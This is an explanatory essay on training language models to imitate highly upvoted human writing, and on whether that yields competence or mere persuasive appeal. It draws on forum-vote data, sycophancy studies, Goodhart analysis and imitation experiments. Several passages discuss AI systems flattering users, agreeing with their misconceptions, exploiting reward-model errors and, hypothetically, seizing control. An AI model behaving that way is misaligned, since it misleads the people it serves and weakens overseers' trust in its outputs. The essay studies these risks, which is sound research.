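# Does imitating the humans an audience approves of produce superhuman persuasion or superhuman competence?

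## Training a model on the writing that audiences like best

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text will continue. Developers train it on a very large quantity of human writing, and their choice of writing shapes what it later produces. Sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange show how many users approved of each post, so one way to choose is to keep only the posts with the highest totals. This is a form of filtered imitation, in which the model copies only the demonstrations that pass a selection rule, in this case a minimum approval score. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the selected posts.

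People disagree about what such a model would become good at. Some expect a safe system that is somewhat more capable than the people it copies. Others expect a system that learns to please, and to sound right, faster than it learns to be right. Either system could be called "superhuman", which here means better than the best relevant human demonstrators at a stated task. For example, a model might collect more votes than any contributor to a medical forum and still diagnose worse than the doctors among them.

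### Prediction, fine-tuning and filtering

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, set out the basic procedure for GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model treats a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

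p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares that prediction with the token the human author wrote. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the author's token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the model's parameters (the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion) to make the penalty slightly smaller next time. The penalty has no term for truth, so if people usually finish a certain sentence with a mistake, the model does best by predicting that mistake.

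This first stage, pretraining, yields a model that continues any text in that text's style and form. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by applying the same penalty to a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically prompts paired with good responses. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *LIMA* that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If they are right, a vote filter applied in pretraining changes what the model can know, while one applied in fine-tuning mostly changes how the model presents what it already knows.

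In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward model trained to predict people's ratings scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Because the scores guide every step of training, they can push the model towards text that no person ever wrote, including text that scores well only because of errors in the reward model. Filtered imitation uses scores only once, before training begins, to select from finished human writing. The model is then trained to match the selected examples, and its own outputs are not scored for approval.

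Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, draws much the same distinction between imitating behavior directly and maximizing a rater's score for how well an action reproduces it. Christiano called maximization the only response "we really understand at the moment", but thought direct imitation was worth trying to fix because it might avoid some of maximization's problems. The distinction is less clear for some methods. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021), a reinforcement learning paper, describes a method that discards recorded actions with low estimated value and imitates the rest. The paper includes a proof that this is a safe way to improve on the recorded behavior. The filter uses estimated success at the task, though, rather than audience approval.

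### Votes in the training of existing models

For years, developers have used audience approval to choose training text. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues wanted web pages that people had already filtered, because hiring people to filter the whole web would have been too expensive. They collected every outbound link on Reddit with at least 3 karma, Reddit's running total of votes, which they took as a sign that users had found the page "interesting, educational, or just funny". The resulting dataset, WebText, drew on 45 million links and contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. This selection was weak because three votes is a low threshold and users were voting on the link, not the prose on the page.

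LIMA is closer to pure imitation of writing that audiences liked. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Of these, 750 came from online communities, including 400 from Stack Exchange, where they took the top answer to a highly rated question if the answer scored at least 10. They also dropped answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, and picked Reddit examples by hand because witty and sarcastic comments there often outscore informative ones. Human judges rated LIMA's responses as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons.

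Zhou and colleagues also compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers with 2,000 unfiltered ones as training data for a smaller model. Filtering raised the average helpfulness rating of the model's responses by half a point on a six-point scale. But the filter selected for style as well as votes, and ChatGPT graded the responses, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from more correct answers.

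Developers can also use votes to train a reward model, which scores text, instead of the model that writes it. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues compiled the Stanford Human Preferences dataset for this purpose. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, each pair replying to the same post. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the compilers kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score, and labeled that comment as the preferred one. A mid-sized model trained on the data could pick the preferred comment 72 to 73% of the time. The compilers warned that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

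Current practice descends from these examples, but indirectly. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to distinguish two piles of text. The first combined high-scoring answers from the Reddit forum ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), where people ask for simple explanations, with machine-written instructions and responses. The second was a random sample of web pages. They then ranked a large web collection by resemblance to the first pile and kept the top 10%. Models of 7 billion parameters trained on the result averaged 41.0 on 22 language tasks, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The average was 35.7 when Wikipedia replaced the first pile, and 38.7 with the original first pile when they kept the top 20%.

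It is doubtful how much the votes contributed to this result. The same experiment included OpenWebText2, a public dataset built, like WebText, from links that Reddit users had upvoted, and it scored only 34.7. The winning dataset may have done better because of its form. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that it consists largely of questions with direct answers. Li and colleagues themselves found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data.

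Developers still use this recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a classifier with ELI5 answers among its positive examples. The developers sorted web pages into twenty quality tiers within each topic and repeated text from the higher tiers more often. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a mixture of ELI5 answers, textbook-style material and text that other language models had scored highly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes language models trained on web text ranked by the developers' own classifier. Measured on general web text, these models used their training computation 1.35 times as efficiently as models trained on text ranked by the DataComp-LM classifier, which still serves as a standard baseline. However, *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained in the same way as DataComp-LM's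 gave some nonsense a 100% chance of being high quality and some clear, informative text a 0% chance.

The Stanford data is also still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for instance, draws on its baking, engineering, philosophy and academic forums. But no leading developer trains by imitation alone. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive base model. A system trained only on well-received human writing is therefore mostly a proposal, and LIMA is the closest existing example.

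### The hope

The proposal is attractive because it seems to offer extra ability without an unfamiliar kind of mind. A model that copies only good human work should perform a little better than the typical demonstrator while doing only what people already do. Different people argue for each of these two benefits.

The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* made an early case that imitation is safe. It proposes recording how a group of cooperative people respond at a keyboard and training a model to respond the same way. It calls this "pretty safe" and attributes the expected gains to running many copies faster than humans think. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues more precisely that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that seized control and let humanity die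 out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and successful training makes such behavior less likely.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises the objection that a model copying human decisions may learn some version of the planning behind them, and may get it slightly wrong, for example by dropping the limits on how far ahead a person plans. Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that imitation is dangerous, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator taking control of its behavior. Even if every rebuttal succeeds, their conclusion is only about extinction. Humans flatter, bluff and slant their arguments, and a faithful imitator will do the same.

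On competence, Ziebart and colleagues observe in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022) that common imitation methods aim to match or exceed average human performance. Their alternative gives the better demonstrations the most influence over training and aims for behavior that is unambiguously better than every demonstration in the set. This requires measures of what makes behavior better, and on a forum the only one available is usually the vote.

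A reply to the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* comes closest to combining the two halves. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted range of actions, instead of taking the single best. The reply argues that this is safer than the alternatives when the training data "is in fact safe and you don't need to filter very hard", and suggests training a student model on the filtered output. How safe that would be depends on how small a fraction the filter keeps.

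### The worry

Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), explains why AI systems' ability to persuade might improve faster than their understanding. An attempt to persuade takes minutes or hours, its effect shows soon, and almost anyone can supply the feedback. A developer can find out whether an explanation convinced people by asking them, but needs someone who knows the field to find out whether it was correct. Even without intending to, developers who train on ordinary customer feedback will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear and confirm their misconceptions.

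Barnes was not certain of this. The evidence that existing persuasion techniques work well is mixed, and evolution should have made people hard to sway in short encounters with strangers. Barnes expected AI companions and assistants that spend months with one person to be more persuasive. The argument is about training on feedback in general, but it also applies to vote-filtered imitation, because upvotes are quick, plentiful feedback, mostly from people who did not check what they read. It applies less strongly there, since the filter can only choose among things that people have written.

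In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Others have forecast that AI would become superhuman at mathematics before persuasion. They argue that evolution has already heavily optimized human persuasion, because it has helped people reproduce for as long as there have been humans, but never selected for proving theorems. A machine therefore has more room to overtake people in mathematics. It can also check its work there, while feedback on whether someone has really changed their mind may take a long time to arrive.

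The forecasts disagree about how quickly feedback on persuasion arrives. Barnes thought it was fast. That is true of a click or a rating at the end of a conversation, but finding out what someone believes a year later is slow. Votes also arrive quickly, but they don't quite measure persuasion.

### Four ways to score one answer

Suppose someone on a household forum asks whether to replace an old refrigerator to save electricity. The top reply, which recommends replacing it, is very funny and gets 2,000 upvotes, mostly from people who already thought old appliances were wasteful. The upvotes reflect the reply's appeal, which is how much readers like it, including those who already agreed. Only two of every hundred readers who had planned to keep their old refrigerators change their minds, so the reply has little persuasiveness, which is the tendency to change what people believe or do.

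The reply makes twenty factual claims, about compressors, door seals and so on, and eighteen (90%) are correct. One of the two errors is a misplaced zero, which puts the old refrigerator's use at 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year instead of 600. This leads to the other error, the claim that a new $900 refrigerator will pay for itself in about a year. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a new model that uses 350 kilowatt-hours a year would save less than $40 a year and take 24 years to pay for itself. The answer fails on competence, because it gets the task wrong, but a filter based only on the 2,000 votes will keep it.

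What a model gains from training on a million answers of this sort depends on four steps. First, people vote on the answers, partly for correctness but also for wit and because they agree. Second, a developer selects answers by their vote totals, and the stricter the selection, the more the remaining answers share the qualities that attracted votes. Third, the model learns to copy those answers. It may pick up a confident tone more readily than a correct figure, because the tone is present in every sentence while the figure depends on facts outside the text. Fourth, the model may surpass the people it learned from, for instance because their separate mistakes cancel out, and it could surpass them in charm, correctness or both.

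## What a high vote score selects for

Even when every vote is honest, the top-scored texts on a forum differ from the rest in several ways. They may be more accurate, they are probably more likable, and many were posted when a lot of people were reading. How much filtering by score selects for each of these traits depends on how strongly the trait affects the score, and on whether accurate texts also tend to be likable.

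### A model of the score

Write a text's score as

S = aC + bP + cL

C is accuracy, P is appeal, and L is luck and visibility, such as the hour of posting or the place on the page. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the candidate texts. The standard deviation measures spread. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of texts lie within one standard deviation of the average. Each weight (a, b or c) is how much the score rises when its variable rises by one standard deviation.

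Suppose a = 0.3, b = 0.6 and c = 0.74, and the three ingredients are independent and follow bell curves. These numbers are invented for illustration. Their squares add up to about 1, so S also has a standard deviation of about 1. Each square is that ingredient's share of the variation in scores, which is 9% for accuracy, 36% for appeal and 55% for luck.

A developer who keeps the top 1% gets texts that average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on S. Multiplying an ingredient's weight by 2.67 gives its average among these texts, which is 0.8 for accuracy and 1.6 for appeal. The filter improves accuracy, but it improves appeal twice as much. Changing the selection strength changes both averages but not their ratio. The top half averages 0.24 on accuracy and 0.48 on appeal, and the top 0.1% averages 1.0 and 2.0.

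Luck rises most, to about 2.0, but a model can't reproduce it by copying the text, because it comes from circumstances such as appearing on a busy morning. If the same top 1% went before new readers with fresh luck, their scores would average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and a model that copied them perfectly could expect about the same. Developers can remove some of the luck, as the Stanford dataset's compilers did by accounting for the order of posting. With no luck in the score, the top 1% would average 1.2 on accuracy and 2.4 on appeal. Removing luck therefore improves the model on both, but appeal still rises twice as much as accuracy.

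So far we have assumed that accuracy and appeal are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The correlation between them, r, would be positive if people who know a subject well also tend to write about it well, and negative if the true answer is usually long and full of exceptions while the wrong one is short and satisfying. Accuracy among the selected texts is then proportional to a + br, because accuracy now also correlates with votes indirectly, through appeal. The following figures use the same weights and the top 1%.

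| Correlation of accuracy and appeal (r) | Average accuracy of the top 1% | Average appeal of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.47 | +1.84 |
| 0 | +0.80 | +1.60 |
| −0.25 | +0.42 | +1.47 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +1.33 |
| −0.7 | −0.37 | +1.20 |

The gain in accuracy falls to zero at r = −a/b, which is −0.5 here. Below that point, the selected texts are less accurate on average than the pool they came from, and stricter selection lowers their accuracy further. This can happen even though a is positive, meaning that readers prefer the more accurate of two equally appealing texts. So evidence that people value truth, other things being equal, isn't enough to show that their votes select for it.

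A correlation of −0.5 would be surprisingly strong across a whole forum, but the threshold depends on a. Where readers can hardly tell a right answer from a wrong one, a might be 0.05, and then any correlation below about −0.08 would make the filter harmful.

### Heavy tails

On bell curves, stricter selection keeps adding accuracy as long as a + br is positive. Other distributions behave differently. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined increasingly strict selection on a flawed score in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They treat the score as the sum of true value and an independent error, and ask what the average true value is among items that score above a threshold. In the vote model, true value is the accuracy term, and the error is appeal plus luck.

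The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a very light tail and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without bound as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, average true value falls back to what it was without selection, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

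How strongly a high vote score selects for accuracy depends on how appeal is distributed. Suppose a score is the sum of appeal and accuracy, and one answer gets an extra point for accuracy. If appeal follows a bell curve, the extra point makes the answer 17 times as likely to clear a threshold of 3 and 43 times as likely to clear a threshold of 4, so accuracy matters more as the threshold rises. If appeal instead has a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding x falls only as 1/x², the extra point makes the answer 23% more likely to clear a threshold of 10 and only 2% more likely to clear a threshold of 100. Nearly all the answers that clear 100 do so because of extreme appeal, and their accuracy is ordinary.

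An extreme filter could thus yield appeal alone, where a moderate one would have yielded some accuracy as well. If luck has the heaviest tail, the strictest filter returns texts that are average in both accuracy and appeal, and the model learns nothing useful from their success. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem in reinforcement learning. For a filter, loosening the threshold works better, because taking the logarithm of the votes makes the tail lighter but leaves the same texts in the top 1%.

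It is unclear how often this happens. When Kwa and colleagues had a reward model score 16,000 responses from a chatbot, the scores formed roughly a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. Forum votes probably have heavier-tailed errors, because popular posts attract more readers and hence more votes. Even with light tails, strict selection may fail if the errors depend on quality. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the score is exact for very good and very bad items and noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then all belong to middling items that were overrated by chance, so strict selection does not improve quality.

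### Votes on Stack Overflow

Measuring what a high vote score selects for requires a forum where someone other than the voters can establish which answers are right. Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's question-and-answer site for programmers, comes close because researchers can check the code posted there against known rules.

*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared the vote scores of secure and insecure answers containing Java code that handles encryption, passwords and secure connections. The researchers selected code that appeared in several near-identical copies and labeled it by hand using fixed criteria, which gave 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, and the secure ones had an average of 5.

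That comparison makes voters look worse than they are. A rank-based test, which asks whether a typical insecure answer outscores a typical secure one, found no difference (p = 0.97). The two results could both hold if a few insecure answers were extremely popular. For most purposes the rank test is the better guide, and it suggests that voters gave security almost no weight. But a filter that keeps only the highest-scoring answers would keep those few popular insecure ones. The other signals on the site were no better at picking out secure answers. Of the answers that askers accepted, 45% were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample.

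Fischer and colleagues suggest reasons why bad advice is popular. One common insecure answer gets rid of a connection error by making the program trust every server. The programmer is grateful that the error is gone, but the connection has lost its protection. The secure fix takes more work. The less accurate answer is therefore more appealing, and readers can't easily see its flaw, a combination that is dangerous under the score model.

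Another reason is that insecure answers were somewhat older, so they had longer to collect votes, and their threads had about twice as many views. The model counts this as visibility, which is supposed to be separate from the text. In practice, an answer's age is also related to its content. Several of the oldest answers recommended MD5, a method of scrambling data that is no longer secure, and a language model trained on the top answers would learn this outdated advice too. Votes also attract more votes. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* cites earlier evidence that displayed scores and accepted marks have misled users into taking insecure advice.

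Voters do a little better at screening out ordinary programming mistakes. *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?* (Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2018) checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts for misuse of programming interfaces, the ready-made commands through which one piece of software uses another. The researchers extracted the usual way of calling 100 Java commands from 380,000 software projects, confirmed 180 patterns against documentation, and compared the posts with those patterns. Potential misuse, such as failing to close a file, appeared in 31% of posts. The rate was 29% among posts that users had accepted or endorsed and 34% among the others, so user approval was only a weak filter. The automatic checker also raised false alarms. Two of the researchers inspected 400 flagged posts and judged that 289 could harm a program that reused the code unchanged.

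More recent findings are mixed. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025), which counted errors in Stack Overflow code, concludes that the community seems to pay more attention to higher-quality solutions. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six earlier security studies on newer data, but not Fischer and colleagues' study of votes. Four of the six gave significantly different results. The two that replicated both concerned the misuse of encryption in Java, where few users have the expertise to correct mistakes.

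One of the studies Jallow and Bugiel repeated had found a slightly smaller share of insecure posts among accepted answers on C, C++ and Android than among the rest (1.67% against 1.99%). On the newer data they found the opposite (7.72% against 6.61%). Neither difference deserves much weight, because when they checked by hand, only 11% of the posts the detection tool flagged were insecure.

These studies suggest that *a* is small and positive for mistakes a reader may notice when running the code, and close to zero for flaws that leave the program working. On general forums, many answers about health, history or money are at least as hard to check as a security flaw. For example, a reader of the refrigerator answer would have to wait years to discover the misplaced zero.

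### Confidence and agreement

Stack Overflow shows how little votes can depend on accuracy, but it shows less about what they depend on instead. The best evidence on that comes from people whom researchers paid to rate the responses of language models, though these raters have more reason to be careful than forum voters do.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score responses for overall quality and another to mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In a further experiment, the researchers instructed the models to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, without telling the raters. They checked a sample of the responses themselves, as a stand-in for experts. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error,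 excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which had the most, although they were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The rise in real errors from 12.5% to 24.6% is uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 responses for each style, and part of it arises because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. But the gap between the 2.2% error rate the crowdworkers found in assertive responses and the real rate of 24.6% is too large for these factors to explain.

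Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run in either direction, since good answers may sound more assured. But if an assertive tone does raise ratings while hiding errors, it both adds to b and reduces a. Other kinds of polish may be harmless. Responses in complex, technical language also tended to get higher quality scores, and the researchers found fewer factual errors in them than in responses written as if for a child (18.6% against 25.0%). So the sign of the correlation between accuracy and appeal depends on the source of the appeal.

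Agreement with the reader is another such source. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data on which responses people find more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices. The model was right on 71% of new pairs. Each feature shifted a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also raised the chance of winning, so both a and b are positive in this dataset.

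The same researchers also showed crowdworkers two responses to each of 266 common misconceptions, one that corrected the mistake with an explanation and one that argued for it convincingly. The crowdworkers, who had no internet access, tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. They were judging someone else's belief, so flattery cannot account for their mistakes. A forum voter who shares the misconception has an additional reason to choose wrongly.

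A newer study makes the preference for agreement look smaller and less worrying. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed three collections of human choices, including the Anthropic data. They had a language model grade how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The share of comparisons won by the more agreeable response exceeded the share won by the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

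Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to a forum, since its voters choose whatever they personally like. Its voters' preference for agreeable responses also looks the worst of the three. When users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the difference in favor of the more agreeable response was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so raters slightly preferred to see the user corrected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it matters how judgments are collected, including who judges and what they are asked to judge. The weights therefore apply to a particular audience and question, not to "human approval" in general.

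### Upvotes and changed minds

A reply can get a high vote total mostly from people who already agreed with it. Suppose 1,000 people read a debate, of whom 900 already hold one view and 100 hold the other. A stirring reply for the majority view gets upvotes from 270 of the 900 and changes nobody's mind. A patient reply for the same view gets upvotes from 90 of the 900 and from 20 opponents it converts. A filter based on votes would keep the stirring reply, by 270 votes to 110, even though only the patient one persuaded anyone.

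Something similar happens with sharing on social media. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analyzed 563,312 messages on three polarizing political issues. They found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional increased a message's spread by 20%. The effect was stronger within liberal and conservative networks than between them. A model trained on popular political messages would therefore encounter more of this language than people ordinarily use, but there isn't much reason to think that the language wins over the other side.

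The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, later the site of a field experiment with AI-written comments, records something closer to persuasion. As *Winning Arguments* (Tan et al., 2016) describes, a user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the user's view, the user answers it with a delta, the symbol for change, and explains how and why the view changed. Readers can also upvote replies, so the forum records both whether a reply changed the poster's view and how readers voted on it.

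Deltas are far scarcer than upvotes. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) reports that original posters awarded 38,165 deltas across 3,690,687 comments on social and political topics, or about 1%. Even among comments the original poster answered, only about 7% earned one.

Upvotes and deltas mostly favor the same kinds of writing. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) reports that the patterns of argument that convince people also tend to get upvoted, and that readers upvoted personal stories on every kind of topic. Arguments from examples and probabilities were more likely than average to earn a delta, though, and readers did not significantly upvote them. A filter on upvotes would therefore select much persuasive writing by accident, but miss some that relies on examples and probabilities.

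Deltas have their own biases. *Change My View?* (2026) notes that a delta is one person's yes-or-no signal and almost certainly misses smaller shifts of opinion. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) finds that comments that win deltas tend to come from people whose values were already closer to the poster's. The users with the most deltas had taken part in more discussions, and so had more chances to win, but their values were not notably closer to the posters'.

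A delta also doesn't show that the winning argument was true. If a developer filtered on deltas, persuasiveness would replace appeal in the score model, and the accuracy of the selected comments would still depend on accuracy's own weight in the score and its correlation with persuasiveness. The developer would have enough data to try this, since 38,165 comments is about 38 times the size of LIMA's training set.

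## What a model picks up from highly rated text

Training on the highest-scoring answers penalizes a model in the same way for mispredicting a stock phrase as for mispredicting a measurement, but some patterns appear in those answers far more often than others.

Suppose a developer selects a million answers, and 100,000 of them end with "Hope this helps!" If training raises the probability of that ending from 1% to 50%, the penalty falls by 3.9 each time, from 4.6 to 0.7, or by about 390,000 in total. Learning that an old refrigerator uses 600 kilowatt-hours a year might lower the penalty on that figure by the same 3.9, but if only three answers mention it, the total reduction is about 12. These numbers are invented, but tone, length and layout do recur in answers on every subject, while most facts appear in only a few. Facts matter a great deal in total, because a million answers contain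 many millions of them, but the model has to learn most of them separately.

Much of the work that makes an answer correct is also missing from the text. A doctor may rule out three other conditions before naming one, and a programmer may run the code on awkward inputs before posting it. If they write down only the conclusion, the model can't copy the checks that led to it.

### A popular answer with a bug in it

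In 2010 the programmer Andreas Lundblad answered a Stack Overflow question about displaying file sizes in readable form, so that 123,456,789 bytes appears as "123.5 MB". Someone had already posted a solution that tried each unit in turn, starting with the largest. Lundblad, who was "chasing reputation" on the site, wanted to top it with something neater, and used a logarithm to calculate the right unit directly. The answer went on to collect over a thousand upvotes. When Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, compared the site's Java code with public software projects, Lundblad's was the snippet that programmers had copied most. It was also wrong, as Lundblad (2019) explains in *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!*

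The code selects the unit before it rounds the number. Given 999,999 bytes, it selects kilobytes because the file is smaller than a megabyte, then rounds 999.999 to one decimal place and prints "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB". Only the 50 largest sizes between one kilobyte and one megabyte trigger this bug, so a programmer testing random sizes in that range would need about 20,000 attempts to hit one. All 22 answers on the page had the same bug or a variation of it, so voters could not have picked a correct one.

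| Part of the task | What a copier needs |
|---|---|
| Writing a short, loop-free function in the style of the site | Exposure to many similar answers |
| Reproducing the logarithm formula for file sizes | This answer, or a copy of it |
| Adapting the formula to seconds, minutes, hours and days | An understanding of why it works, and hence of why it fails here |
| Printing the right unit for 999,999 bytes | A test or calculation at the boundary, which none of the 22 answers got right |

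An imitator can produce the answers in the first two rows without understanding logarithms, and those answers are useful. The copied code works as well as the original, which is correct for nearly every file. So copying can transmit competence when the whole solution is on the page and the new question matches the old one. But an imitator that had learned only what the solution looks like would also use the formula in the third row, where it doesn't work. The formula requires every unit to be the same multiple of the one before, but a minute is 60 seconds, an hour is 60 minutes and a day is 24 hours.

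When Lundblad corrected the boundary error, another error appeared near the top of the range, because Java stores very large numbers imprecisely. Fixing that one required knowledge of number formats that was not evident in the original answer.

### Imitations of ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's responses and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Their models imitated ChatGPT rather than a crowd of people, but the training method was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Many of the examples were conversations that users had chosen to share online, so the selection was also a little like a vote.

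"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's responses. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated around 70% of the best model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

The researchers also measured how closely the imitations followed ChatGPT's style. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT responses to the same prompt, so it shows roughly the best score an imitator could get.

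| Measure of style | Before imitation | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The model picked up an authoritative tone first. By 20 million tokens, 99% of its responses were authoritative, but it used a list in only half the cases where ChatGPT did.

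Imitation did not improve the models' factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. Coding and general knowledge did not improve either. In one case, the researchers asked an imitation model to compare two machine learning methods. It gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong.

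The falls in score may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training did not match the style of the tests, and Natural Questions accepts only exact answers, so a correct name inside a chatty sentence could count as a mistake. The lack of any gain is harder to explain away. Crowdworkers judged that the model had closed most of the gap with ChatGPT, but it closed almost none of the gap on these tests.

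Narrower imitation worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs resembling the test. When they trained the larger model on those alone, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. The 6,000 pairs could hardly have contained the answers to most of the test questions, so the model probably learned mainly to retrieve facts it already had and to state them in the form the test required.

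Since then, developers have had much more success with distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, particularly when the examples are long worked solutions that they have checked for correctness. "False promise" is therefore too strong a verdict on imitation in general. The later successes still fit the file-size example, because a worked solution gives the model much of the reasoning to copy, while a popular forum answer often leaves it out.

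The models also produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's responses. This gives some support to the hope that a model trained by imitation will learn its demonstrators' good behavior as well as their style.

### Facts the model did not already have

Imitation can also cause problems when the writer knows more than the model. Suppose a forum expert names the exact year a bridge opened, and the model has no information about that bridge. Training still rewards the model for producing a precise date. It may learn the date, or it may learn to answer such questions with precise dates even when it has no basis for them.

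Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first asked the model each factual question many times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets of facts with different shares of unknowns, and tested each copy on questions outside its training set.

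The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Developers often stop training when performance on a separate set of questions peaks, which happened here after five to ten passes through the data. At that point the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the copies had learned few of them. After 50 passes the copies had learned them all, and their accuracy had fallen. A copy trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. Much of that loss was on facts the original model had reliably got right, where accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

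A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the copy gets right, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If newly learned facts make up another tenth of the training set, accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points. Learning where unfamiliar places are could also make the model worse at other kinds of question, such as naming the founders of companies.

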